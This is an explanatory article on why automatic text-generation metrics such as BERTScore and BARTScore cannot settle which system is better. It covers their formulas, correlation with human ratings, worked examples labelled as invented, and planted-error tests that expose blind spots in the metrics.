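# Why automatic metrics such as BERTScore and BARTScore cannot settle which text generator is better, and when human evaluation is needed

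## What it takes to show that one text generator is better

Natural language generation is the branch of computing that deals with programs that write text. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Text Generation*, divide it into five tasks: open-ended writing, summarisation, translation, paraphrasing and question answering. A *system* is any program that does one of these tasks, such as a translator, summariser or chatbot.

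People who build text generators need to know whether a new one writes better than the old one. Asking readers is slow and expensive, so most researchers use an automatic metric, a program that takes a generated text and returns a number. Two of the best known are BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare the text's words with those of a reference text written by a person, and BARTScore, which uses the probability that a neural language model assigns to the text. Researchers average the numbers over a test set and often report the system with the higher average as the better one. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, found automatic metrics in about 95% of the 3,334 papers they analysed.

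A higher average score is a fact about the metric, though, and the claim that researchers want to make is about readers.

### The quantity in dispute

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, write that claim down precisely. Take an input $x$, say a news article that needs a summary, from the whole population of inputs that a system $S$ might receive. A person reads the output $S(x)$ and gives it a score $H(S(x))$, following some instruction such as "rate this summary from 0 to 100". The true quality of the system is the score it would get on average,

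$$\mu_S = \mathbb{E}[H(S(x))],$$

where the average runs over all inputs and an endless supply of ratings. For two systems A and B that answer the same inputs, the quantity of interest is the difference $\delta = \mu_A - \mu_B$. Its sign identifies the better system and its size shows by how much.

Most papers focus mainly on which generator is better. The size of the difference also matters when someone has to pay for it. If A costs twice as much to run as B, an improvement of half a point on a 100-point scale may be real but not worth the extra money.

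Measuring $\delta$ exactly would take endless ratings, so researchers estimate it. They take a number of *segments* (test items, such as sentences or documents, with each system's output for them), have people rate both outputs, and average the differences. That average does not systematically favour either system, but with few ratings it can easily have the wrong sign. Wei and Jia describe an example from the 2020 round of WMT, the yearly machine translation conference that ranks both systems and metrics against human ratings. The first human evaluation contradicted most metrics on which of two translation systems was better, but the organisers' second human evaluation supported the metrics.

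So a human evaluation is itself an estimate of $\delta$, and sometimes a poor one. If a metric $F$ replaces the rater, the average difference converges, as the test set grows, to $\mathbb{E}[F(A(x)) - F(B(x))]$, which is a different quantity from $\delta$. With a large enough test set, the metric will favor the same system as human raters only if the two quantities have the same sign.

### Many good answers

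The generated text under evaluation is the *candidate*. A *reference* is a text a person wrote for the same input, used as the model answer. A reference-based metric scores the candidate by how closely it resembles the reference. A reference-free metric usually scores it using the source instead, such as the article being summarized.

The oldest metrics still in wide use are reference-based and count shared word sequences. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed scoring a translation by the share of its one- to four-word sequences that also occur in the references, with a penalty for translations that are too short. *ROUGE* (2004) applied the idea to summaries, counting the word sequences and word pairs that a candidate summary shares with human-written ones.

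Similarity to a reference is a reasonable stand-in for quality as long as good answers look alike, and even in translation they often don't. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn give an example from a 2005 evaluation in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*. The reference said that Iran's foreign minister would boycott a conference after Jordan's king accused Iran of meddling in Iraq. One system wrote that the minister "will not attend" and that the king accused Iran of "interfering". Two judges gave this translation 5 and 4 out of 5 for how much of the meaning it conveyed. Another system produced a garbled sentence that left out the boycott, and the judges gave it 3 and 2. The good translation got no credit for its paraphrases, and the two had nearly the same number of word sequences matching the reference: 24 single words and 12 four-word sequences for the good one,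 27 and 10 for the garbled one.

Comparison with references is easiest for translation, because the source fixes what the text has to convey. The writer of a summary also chooses which facts to keep, and two careful writers will choose differently. In a conversation or a story, the preceding text puts almost no limits on what the next reply or scene can be. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2023), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, conclude from two decades of studies that comparison with references gets less reliable the more open-ended the task is. Yang and colleagues point out that older datasets make this worse because they typically supply a single reference per input, while current language models are good at producing valid answers that are worded differently.

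### Several kinds of good

Even without the problem of many answers, "better" would be ambiguous, because readers value several things in a text. A text is fluent if it reads as natural, correct language, and coherent if its parts fit together. It is factually accurate if what it states is true, or at least follows from the source, and relevant if it covers what matters for the task. A text can easily have some of these qualities and lack others. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a summary that turned a "former London mayoral candidate" into a "former London mayor". The English is correct and the topic is right, but the statement is false.

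Different dimensions of quality can be nearly unrelated across a set of texts. Gehrmann and colleagues report a reanalysis of a 2004 summarisation contest in which the language quality of summaries had almost no correlation with how well they covered the source, although decent language was a precondition for high coverage. Dimensions can also trade off against each other. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (2024) found that, in human ratings of a whole collection, more accurate translations tended to be more fluent, presumably because some sentences are easier to translate well. Among different translations of the same sentence, however, the more accurate ones tended to be less fluent.

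*You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) reports a more worrying finding for anyone choosing between two strong systems. Accuracy and fluency rose together among weak translation systems but moved in opposite directions among the best ones. The company Unbabel had evidently tuned its entry to COMET, a metric that is fitted to human ratings and mostly rewards accuracy. The entry scored well on accuracy at the expense of fluency.

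So between good systems, the sign of $\delta$ can depend on how much weight each quality gets. If A averages 4.5 out of 5 for fluency and 3.5 for accuracy, and B the other way round, they tie when the two qualities are weighted equally, but a hospital would pick B because accuracy matters more there. Human raters who give one overall score choose the weights themselves, and their instructions influence that choice, so a human evaluation has to state which quality it measures. The same applies to metrics, but few papers do this. In 50 papers that Yang and colleagues' annotators checked by hand, only 21% to 36% of the mentions of a metric came with a statement of which quality it was meant to measure. A single metric also seems unable to cover every quality. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026) tested 32 metrics on texts in a requested personal style and found none that did well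 across every language and every dimension.

### Measuring how well a metric agrees with people

The standard defence of a metric is that its scores correlate with human ratings. Researchers call testing this correlation *meta-evaluation*, and they mostly use three coefficients. All three run from −1 (perfect disagreement) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (perfect agreement).

Pearson's $r$ measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when human scores are plotted against metric scores. Because it depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores, a single extreme point can change it a lot. Callison-Burch and colleagues plotted seven Arabic-to-English entries from the 2005 evaluation. The entry that produced the "will not attend" sentence ranked first with the human judges and sixth by BLEU. The square of Pearson's $r$ between BLEU and the ratings for meaning was 0.14 with that entry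 and 0.87 without it. An outlier can also make a metric look better than it is, since one very bad system that both the judges and the metric place last raises the coefficient.

Spearman's $\rho$ is Pearson's coefficient applied to ranks, so only the order counts. Kendall's $\tau$ is the plainest. It goes through all pairs of items, counts those that the metric and the people put in the same order (concordant pairs) and those they put in opposite order (discordant pairs), and computes

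$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant} - \text{discordant}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Any of these can apply to single outputs or to whole systems, and the choice makes a large difference. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives the usual formulas. Let $X$ hold the human scores and $Y$ the metric scores of $m$ systems on $n$ segments, and let $C$ be one of the coefficients above. Then

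$$r_{\text{segment}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(X_i, Y_i), \qquad r_{\text{system}} = C(\bar{X}, \bar{Y}).$$

*Segment-level correlation* asks, for each test item, whether the metric orders the $m$ outputs as people do, and then averages over items. *System-level correlation* first averages each system's scores over all items and then compares the $m$ averages. (Some studies pool all the outputs into one big correlation instead, which *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) lists as a separate variant, so two "segment-level" figures from different papers may not be comparable.)

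A metric can judge single texts poorly and still look excellent when its scores are averaged over many texts. Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to be used on such averages. If every reference reads "economy of East Asia", a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses points unfairly, but they expected such errors to affect all systems alike and average out over a large test set. In their test on five "systems", two of which were human translators, BLEU's correlation with human judgments was 0.99 for one group of judges and 0.96 for another. Outside translation, *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) also concluded that metrics were reasonable indicators for systems but unreliable for sentences, and *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) warned that the choice between these levels strongly affects how good a metric appears. Recent papers tend to report both levels. *DiffScore*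 (2026), for example, gives Kendall and Spearman correlations for segments, and Pearson and Spearman correlations for systems.

The system-level correlation seems to be the relevant one because $\delta$ is a difference between averages, but over just two systems it can only be +1 or −1, since a straight line always passes through two points. A figure such as 0.9 must come from a larger pool of systems, often other people's older ones, and citing it as evidence that A beats B assumes that it carries over to A and B.

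### A worked example

Suppose that four systems have these averages, which are invented for the purpose:

| System | Average human rating (0–100) | Average metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 0.90 |
| B | 80 | 0.91 |
| C | 71 | 0.84 |
| D | 60 | 0.75 |

The metric orders five of the six pairs of systems as people do and reverses one, so Kendall's $\tau$ is $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$. Spearman's $\rho$ is 0.80. Pearson's $r$ is 0.99, because C and especially D score well below the leaders on both scales and the four points fall almost on a line. Reporting only Pearson's $r$ would make the metric look nearly perfect.

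The metric ranks A and B in the wrong order. A team picking a system to release could reject D without a metric, so its choice is between A and B, and the metric scores the worse one higher. The 2005 Arabic entries show that a metric can misrank the best system in a real evaluation. If the metric had swapped C and D instead, $\tau$ and $\rho$ would be exactly the same, but the mistake would not affect the team's choice. The coefficients weight every pair, or every rank, equally, however much depends on it.

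The 0.67 is weak evidence. Of the 24 possible orders of four systems, four have at most one pair in the wrong order, so a metric that ranked the systems at random would score 0.67 or higher one time in six.

### Two claims about metrics

One defense of metrics is that they are now good enough to replace people. The strongest evidence for this comes from translation. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, scored human annotators alongside the metrics and found that the best metrics often ranked level with the annotators or above them, though the paper gives several reasons for caution about calling this parity. Outside translation, results are more mixed. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, replaced one of three human labels per item with a large language model's label and checked whether agreement among the three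 fell by no more than a small margin. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%), and in 95 (47%) when each model used its best prompting technique. Results depended most on the task, with every model passing on one dataset and none passing on four others.

Gehrmann and colleagues make the more modest claim that human evaluation remains essential and metrics complement it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) goes further by combining the two to estimate $\delta$. Human ratings on some of the segments keep the metric's errors from biasing the estimate, and metric scores on all the segments reduce the number of ratings needed for a given precision. On this view, a metric can be useful even if its scores alone would favor the wrong generator.

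## How BERTScore and BARTScore compute their scores

BLEU and ROUGE give no credit for a correct word that the reference does not contain. BERTScore and BARTScore avoid this problem by using a neural network already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, so "will not attend" can earn some credit when the reference has "boycott". BERTScore measures how close the network's vectors for the candidate's words are to its vectors for the reference's words. BARTScore uses the network's predictions to measure how probable the candidate's words are, given some other text.

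Neither metric is trained on human ratings. This makes both easy to apply to a new task, but it also means that neither formula includes a term for a reader's judgment of the text.

### Turning words into vectors

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the flaw in BLEU that it aims to fix. If the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above the correct paraphrase, "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first repeats "people like" and the second repeats only "cars".

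A program called a tokenizer first splits a text into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into pieces. A network such as BERT then turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. BERT learned to do this mostly by guessing words hidden in sentences. Each vector, called a contextual embedding, depends on the whole sentence, so "bank" gets one vector beside "river" and another beside "loan".

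Write $\mathbf{r}_i$ for the vector of the $i$-th token of the reference and $\mathbf{c}_j$ for the vector of the $j$-th token of the candidate. BERTScore measures how alike the two tokens are by $s_{ij}$, the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{r}_i \cdot \mathbf{c}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{r}_i \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{c}_j \rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. BERTScore first scales every vector to length 1, so the denominator is 1 and the cosine equals the dot product $\mathbf{r}_i \cdot \mathbf{c}_j$.

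### Matching, precision and recall

BERTScore next pairs every reference token with whichever candidate token lies closest to it, and averages those best similarities. That average is the recall. Starting from the candidate's tokens instead gives the precision, and F1 combines the two:

$$R = \frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{i=1}^{n_r}\max_{j}\, s_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c}\max_{i}\, s_{ij}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

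Here $n_r$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of tokens in the reference and the candidate. Recall falls when the candidate leaves out something in the reference, and precision falls when it adds something not in the reference. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for general use, although on image captions recall agreed with human judgments far better than F1 did.

BERTScore matches tokens greedily, pairing each token with its best match in the other text even if other tokens are already paired with that match. Three candidate tokens can therefore all match the same reference token, whereas BLEU lets each word sequence in the reference match only once. MoverScore, which another group developed at about the same time, looks for the best overall assignment between the two texts. Zhang and colleagues tried that procedure in place of greedy matching and found no consistent improvement.

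These formulas don't use word order directly either. It affects the score only through the vectors, because moving one word changes the context of all the others.

### A false sentence with the higher score

In this example, the reference is "the drug works" and the two candidates are "the drug fails", which is false, and "this medicine helps", which is correct. Here are made-up similarities for the false candidate.

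| Reference token | the | drug | fails | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| drug | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| works | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The best match in each row and column lies on the diagonal, so precision, recall and F1 are all $(0.95 + 0.93 + 0.82)/3 = 0.90$. Suppose the tokens of "this medicine helps" match "the", "drug" and "works" at 0.85, 0.88 and 0.84. These average 0.86, so the false sentence scores higher.

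It scores higher because it copies two of the reference's three words. It gains 0.15 in the sum from those two words and loses only 0.02 on the word that decides whether the sentence is true. "Works" and "fails" have a similarity as high as 0.82 because opposites tend to get similar vectors. This is probably because the network learns by filling in blanks, and opposites often fit the same blanks.

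Adding words can also change a sentence's meaning while leaving its score high. Suppose the candidate is "the drug works in mice". The three shared words match at 0.97, 0.96 and 0.94, and the best matches for the two added words are 0.78 and 0.80. Recall is then 0.96, precision is 0.89 and F1 is 0.92. A doctor would read this candidate as a very different claim from the reference, yet it scores well above the correct paraphrase.

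BERTScore can rate a translation that gets a fact wrong above one that is correct. Zhang and colleagues took 560 machine translations from German, each paired with a reference translation, and ranked the pairs by similarity, once by human score and once by BERTScore. One translation said that job seekers lacked English where the reference said German. Human judges ranked this pair 558th, but BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another translation gave a man's height as "about 1,80 metres" where the reference said "about 5ft 11in tall". Human judges ranked this pair 124th, but BERTScore ranked it 551st. The paper chose these cases because the rankings disagreed, so they illustrate the kind of error but not how common it is. *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors* (2021) tested whether metrics prefer a true paraphrase to a false one that shares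 more words with the original. On average the metrics leaned towards the true paraphrase, but the shared words misled BERTScore more than they misled two metrics that use a single vector for the whole sentence.

### Weights, models and layers

In the drug example "the" counts as much as "works". An optional setting changes this by weighting each token by its inverse document frequency (idf), which is high for rare tokens. With $M$ reference sentences in the test set,

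$$\text{idf}(w) = -\log\left(\frac{\text{number of references containing } w}{M}\right),$$

and the weighted recall is

$$R_{\text{idf}} = \frac{\sum_i \text{idf}_i\,\max_j s_{ij}}{\sum_i \text{idf}_i},$$

where $\text{idf}_i$ is the weight of the $i$-th reference token.

Suppose that "the" occurs in 60% of the references, "drug" in 5% and "works" in 2%. With natural logarithms, their weights are 0.51, 3.00 and 3.91. The weighted recall is 0.873 for "the drug fails" and 0.857 for "this medicine helps". The gap shrinks from 0.043 to 0.017, but the false sentence still scores higher. On real data, Zhang and colleagues found that the weighting clearly helped on image captions, but in translation it helped only a little or not at all. They left it off by default. According to the documentation of their software package, *BERTScore*, the weights also become unreliable when there are few references.

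The choice of network matters more. Zhang and colleagues tried twelve and chose RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer successor of BERT, for English. Each layer produces its own vector for every token, and the last layer's vectors are not the best ones. So the researchers computed scores from every layer and kept the layer whose scores agreed best with human ratings of single translations from the 2016 round of WMT. That was the 17th layer for RoBERTa-large and the 7th for XLNet-large, which also has 24 layers. Human ratings therefore do affect BERTScore through this one setting. Someone who uses the metric on dialogue or stories is using a layer chosen because it did well on translations.

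The package now supports about 130 networks. Its default for English is still RoBERTa-large, but the documentation recommends the newer DeBERTa-xlarge-MNLI because its scores agree better with human ratings. Some papers use the recommended network, such as *Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT* (2025), which tests assistants for chip-design software. A BERTScore of 0.88 in one paper and 0.90 in another may therefore come from different networks, in which case they can't be compared. A different version of the software that splits up the text can also change the score. So with every result, the package prints a short code that records the network, layer, weighting and software versions, and its developers ask authors to publish this code.

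How the text is prepared also affects the score. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) removed stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of") before scoring, using various stopword lists. BERTScore's F1 changed the most of the three metrics compared, and removing stopwords never improved it.

BERTScore also has a length limit. Networks such as BERT and RoBERTa take at most 512 tokens, two of which are markers, and the BERTScore package cuts off the rest. If two systems write long reports that are identical for the first 510 tokens and differ after that, they get the same BERTScore.

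### Rescaling

A cosine can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, but BERTScores usually fall in a much narrower range. *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by the metric's developers, gives that range as 0.85 to 0.95 with RoBERTa-large. A newcomer may therefore take a score of 0.86 to mean that the text is very good, when it is near the bottom of the usual range.

To find out what a bad score looks like, Zhang and colleagues paired random sentences from a large crawl of the web and averaged the BERTScores of these unrelated pairs. Call the average $b$. The rescaled recall is

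$$\hat{R} = \frac{R - b}{1 - b},$$

and precision and F1 get the same treatment, each with its own $b$. An unrelated pair now scores about 0 and a perfect match scores 1. In the package's own example a raw F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which implies a $b$ of about 0.83 for RoBERTa-large. On one set of German-to-English translations the average fell from 0.9311 to 0.5758.

With $b = 0.83$, the scores of the drug sentences go from 0.90 and 0.86 to 0.41 and 0.16. The correct paraphrase now scores not much better than a random sentence, which reflects more accurately how the metric treats it. But the order stays the same, because subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive constant can't change which of two numbers is larger. Pearson's $r$ and Kendall's $\tau$ with human ratings don't change either.

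Rescaling makes differences look bigger. Dividing by 0.17 multiplies every gap by almost six, so a lead of 0.002 becomes 0.012. Zhang and colleagues list two English-to-French systems with the same BLEU score whose raw recall was 0.8869 and 0.8873. Rescaling cannot show whether a reader would notice that difference.

### BARTScore: how probable is the text?

Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021) argued in *BARTScore* that metrics like BERTScore use only part of what the network has learned. The network is trained to predict text, but BERTScore discards the part that makes the predictions. They proposed instead to score a text by the probability the network assigns to it.

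BART is a network with two parts. The encoder reads a text $x$, and the decoder writes a text $y$ one token at a time. It learned by restoring passages that its developers had damaged. At every step the decoder assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, depending on $x$ and on the tokens of $y$ so far. To score a finished text BART doesn't need to write anything. The program feeds it the text and reads off, at each step, the probability of the token that actually comes next. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text:

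$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens in $y$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the $t$-th. Such products get tiny, so BARTScore uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\text{BARTScore} = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \omega_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

The weights $\omega_t$ could give some tokens more influence. Yuan and colleagues tried idf weighting, ignoring stopwords and a few other schemes, but none did better than equal weights. A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and a score nearer to 0 is better.

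The formula leaves it open which text is $x$ and which is $y$, and the paper uses it in four ways.

| Direction | What BART predicts | Name in the paper | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source to candidate | the candidate, from the source | Faithfulness | factual accuracy, fluency, coherence, relevance |
| Reference to candidate | the candidate, from the reference | Precision | whether the reference supports the candidate's content |
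| Candidate to reference | the reference, from the candidate | Recall | how much of the reference's content the candidate covers |
| Both of the last two | average of the two scores | F score | general overlap in meaning, as in translation |

BARTScore's source-to-candidate direction needs no reference, unlike BLEU and ordinary BERTScore. In the candidate-to-reference direction, BART predicts the reference from the candidate and never predicts the candidate itself. If the reference is "the drug works" and the candidate is "the drug works and cures every cancer", BART can still predict the reference easily, so the false addition may barely lower the score.

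### Sum or average

"Equal weights" can mean that every $\omega_t$ is 1, which makes the score a sum, or that every $\omega_t$ is $1/m$, which makes it an average. Each extra token lowers the sum. For example, if BART gives every token in two summaries a probability of 0.6, the sum is −2.55 for a summary of five tokens and −5.11 for one of ten, while the average is −0.51 for both.

The released scoring program, *bart_score.py*, averages the log-probabilities over the tokens in the predicted text, and the accompanying notes, *BARTScore*, describe the result as the average log-likelihood of the target tokens. The paper's appendix also divides by length in its formula for a variant with added phrases. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis*, write BARTScore as an average, while Wang, Larionov and colleagues (2025),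 in *ContrastScore*, write the general formula behind it as a sum. Anyone who reimplements the metric from a formula should check which one it uses, because a sum strongly favours short summaries.

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens makes the score depend on how the tokenizer splits words. Suppose a summary contains a rare surname with a probability of 0.05. If the tokenizer keeps the name whole, its log-probability is −3.00. If the tokenizer cuts it into three pieces, the first may have a probability of 0.05 and the others 0.9 and 0.95, because the rest of a name is easy to guess from its start. The total hardly changes (−3.15), but the average over the three pieces is −1.05, so the unlikely name lowers the summary's score less. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, reports this problem in comparisons of the probabilities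 of paired sentences. Summed log-probabilities favoured the shorter sentence, and dividing by length didn't remove the bias but only made it depend on how the tokenizer cuts words.

This problem mostly disappears in the candidate-to-reference direction. BART predicts the same reference for every system, so all the systems' scores on that item are computed over the same tokens.

### A correct word that costs too much

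In this example, the reference is "She went home on foot, in no hurry" and the candidate is "She walked home slowly". Each word counts as one token. The first row of the table shows the probabilities that BART assigns to the candidate's words, given the reference. All the probabilities are made up.

| Candidate | Token probabilities | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| She walked home slowly | 0.5, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 | −0.59 |
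| She drove home slowly | 0.5, 0.1, 0.8, 0.6 | −0.93 |
| She strolled home slowly | 0.5, 0.05, 0.8, 0.6 | −1.11 |

For the first candidate the average is $(-0.69 - 0.92 - 0.22 - 0.51)/4 = -0.59$, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.56 per token. "Strolled" is correct, and arguably the best word of the three, since it already contains the lack of hurry. It is also less common, and at a probability of 0.05 it brings the score down to −1.11. "Drove" contradicts the reference and scores better. Any false word would, as long as BART gave it more than 0.05. (The example holds the other probabilities fixed. In reality they would shift a little as well, since each depends on the words before it.)

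Lu and colleagues report BART's token scores for a short translation. The reference is "Mike goes to the bookstore" and the candidate is "Jerry goes to bookstore happily". BART gave "Jerry" a log-probability of −15.16 and "happily" −14.51, which together make up four fifths of the total over all the tokens. The low scores therefore fall on the two real errors. But when "Jerry" was corrected to "Mike", the new name still got only −4.06, a probability of less than 2%, although it appears in the reference that BART was given. "Bookstore", also correct, got about −5.5, perhaps because BART gave "the" a high probability at that position.

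The two metrics also differ in how much a single word can change the score. In a text of 20 tokens, lowering one match from 0.95 to 0.80 reduces BERTScore by less than 0.01. Lowering one probability from 0.4 to 0.001 reduces BARTScore by 0.30, about half of the −0.59 in the example above. A single wrong word therefore tends to have little effect on BERTScore, while a single improbable word lowers BARTScore sharply, whether it is wrong or merely unusual.

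### Fine-tuned and prompted versions

Yuan and colleagues tested the original BART and versions with further training (fine-tuning). They fine-tuned one version to summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles, then made another by training that version on 30,000 examples of paraphrases, which took less than an hour on two graphics cards. The paraphrase training helped in scoring translations, where a candidate and its reference should mean the same thing, but made BART worse at checking a short summary against a long article. This makes sense, since a summary isn't a paraphrase of the article.

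The BARTScore paper also tests prompts, which are short phrases added to the text to steer the network. It uses 70 phrases such as "in short" and "to sum up" for scoring a summary from its source, and 34 such as "in other words" for comparing a candidate with a reference. Each phrase is placed before the text that BART has to predict, and the scores are averaged over all the phrases. This would have taken too long for translation, so the paper uses only "Such as", the phrase that worked best on older data. Adding it improved agreement with human ratings on several language pairs, although it has no bearing on the meaning, which shows how indirectly the score relates to quality. Almost all the phrases helped when the human ratings concerned overlap in content, but only a few helped when they concerned factual accuracy.

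BARTScore's released code defaults to the version trained on news summaries. Researchers who report using BARTScore without further detail probably used that version, whatever kind of text they were scoring. The code also truncates the input at 1,024 tokens, so if a candidate summary includes a fact from the end of a long article, BART computes the fact's probability without the passage it comes from.

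### Making BARTScore readable can change the winner

A score of −2.3 means little to most people, so some researchers convert it. The chip-design study divides the score that the reference gets when BART predicts it from itself by the score of the candidate predicted from the reference:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\text{BARTScore}(\text{reference} \to \text{reference})}{\text{BARTScore}(\text{reference} \to \text{candidate})}.$$

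Both numbers are negative, so the ratio is positive, and it normally lies between 0 and 1. Unlike BERTScore's rescaling, the ratio isn't linear in the candidate's score, so it can change which system has the higher average. For example, if there are two test items and the reference scores −0.5 against itself on both, system A might score −0.6 and −4.0 while system B scores −1.5 twice. The raw averages are −2.3 for A and −1.5 for B, so B ranks higher. The ratios are 0.83 and 0.125 for A, which average 0.48, and 0.33 twice for B, so A ranks higher. The ratio rewards a system for a few near-perfect outputs and hardly penalizes a terrible one, while the raw average does the reverse. Neither is obviously the right way to compare the two systems, and if a paper reports only one, its readers can't choose between them.

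### Similarity and predictability

BERTScore and BARTScore both improve on word-overlap metrics such as BLEU. In one of the 560 sentence pairs that Zhang and colleagues ranked by similarity, the reference attributes a view of Serbia to "opinion in Hungary" and the translation attributes it to "Hungarian view". Human judges ranked the pair 23rd, BERTScore 96th and BLEU 465th. BERTScore is also fast: it scored 2,998 sentences in 15.6 seconds on an ordinary graphics card of the time, compared with 5.4 seconds for BLEU. BARTScore doesn't need word-by-word matching. A garbled sentence lowers the probability of each next word, even if all the right words are there. BARTScore can also compare a summary directly with its article.

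BERTScore measures how similar a candidate is to a reference text. A word-for-word copy of the reference gets the highest score, even if the reference contains mistakes, and a translation that improves on the reference loses points for the improvement. Better vectors wouldn't change this. The BERTScore package can reduce the problem by using the closest of several references, but only if someone has written them.

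BARTScore measures how well the BART network can predict a text. In the source-to-candidate direction, the best possible score goes to the text to which BART assigns the highest probability, and for the default version this is a summary in the style of CNN and the Daily Mail. Yuan and colleagues welcome this link between summarisers and metrics because any progress in building summarisers can then yield a better metric. But when the metric compares two summarisers, the one whose output is more like BART's has an advantage that has nothing to do with readers' judgments. They also found that the metric was worse at ranking systems that copy sentences from the article than at ranking systems that write their own.

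BARTScore also uses the same source-to-candidate score to measure factual accuracy, fluency and coherence. When two strong systems are compared, one can be more accurate and the other more fluent, and a single probability cannot show this. Wang and colleagues warn that a metric which relies on one model's probabilities may prefer fluent but less accurate text. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) defines a bias of this sort for language models prompted to rate text. An evaluator has likelihood bias if, compared with people, it overrates probable sentences and underrates improbable ones. The paper measures this by the Spearman correlation between a text's log-probability and the gap between the evaluator's rating and the human one. Probability biases the ratings of prompted models, whereas BARTScore uses probability as the rating itself.

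Replacing BART with a larger language model is easy, since the formula works for any model that predicts text, and a metric called GPTScore does this. Wang and colleagues tried to correct the probabilities as well. Their metric uses a strong model and a weak one, and scores each token by

$$\log\left|\,p_{\text{strong}} - \gamma\, p_{\text{weak}}\right|,$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a token to which both models give 0.6 counts as 0.3, while a token with 0.6 from the strong model and 0.1 from the weak one counts as 0.55. Words that any model would have guessed therefore earn less. On translations from 2023, a pair of Llama models with 8 and 3 billion parameters reached an average Pearson correlation with human scores of 0.572 when predicting from the source, against 0.566 for the larger model alone. When predicting from the reference the figures were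 0.560 and 0.536. The correction also weakened the preference for probable text, but the gain in agreement with people is small, and the result is still a measure of what two models expect to read.

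## Errors that the scores miss

The similarity values that made "The drug fails" outscore a correct paraphrase were invented to produce that result. To find out whether real metrics make such mistakes, researchers take a good text, add a known error and compare the scores of the two versions. They don't need human ratings, because adding a stray "not" to a correct sentence or cutting off its last third clearly makes it worse.

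### How a planted-error test works

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, ran a wide range of these tests on BERTScore, BARTScore and five other metrics built on neural networks. Their translation data contained 1,000 German texts, mostly single sentences, each with two human translations into English. They used one translation as the candidate and the other as the reference, and took the average score as the baseline. They then damaged every candidate in the same way, left the references unchanged and scored the set again. A metric fails if the damaged set doesn't score lower than the intact one. Many kinds of damage can be applied in increasing amounts, and the score must then fall with each increase. For example, cutting 20% of the words off the end must lower the score more than cutting 10%.

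The test data included 100 news articles for summarization, each with its published summary as the candidate and ten other human summaries as references. They also included 100 passages from TED talks, each about seven sentences long because a one-sentence text has no sentences to shuffle.

The other five metrics were MoverScore, UniEval, COMET, BLEURT and PRISM. UniEval feeds a network yes-or-no questions, such as whether a summary is coherent, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. BLEURT and COMET are networks trained on human ratings, while PRISM uses the probabilities of a translation model. COMET and PRISM also have reference-free versions.

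### Damage that raises the score

Most metrics passed most of the tests. In the cases below, the damaged text scored higher than the intact one.

| Damage | Metric | Intact | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole article instead of summarising it | BARTScore, source to candidate | −1.376 | −0.368 |
| Copy the whole article instead of summarising it | BERTScore recall | 0.266 | 0.332 |
| Copy the whole article instead of summarising it | UniEval, overall | 0.864 | 0.920 |
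| Leave the German text untranslated | COMET, reference-free | 0.114 | 0.126 |
| Repeat the last four words of a translation 30 times | BARTScore F score | −2.168 | −1.652 |
| Replace the summary with a sentence praising itself | UniEval, overall | 0.864 | 0.905 |

BARTScore's failures follow from its formula, which averages the log-probabilities of the words in a text. After a few repetitions of a phrase, the network can predict the next word almost with certainty, and every near-certain word raises the average. A copied article is just as easy to predict from the original. Summing the log-probabilities instead lowers the copy's score, but it also favors summaries that are too short.

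BERTScore's F1 fell from 0.223 to 0.065 when He and colleagues used the whole article as the summary, but it did not fall when they cut off the end of a summary. Recall fell, as it should, while precision rose enough to cancel the loss. They suspect that summaries of the same article tend to agree on the opening facts and differ later, so cutting the end removes the words that match the references worst. Every metric passed the truncation test on the German texts, because the two human translations differed by only a few words and any missing part was easy to detect.

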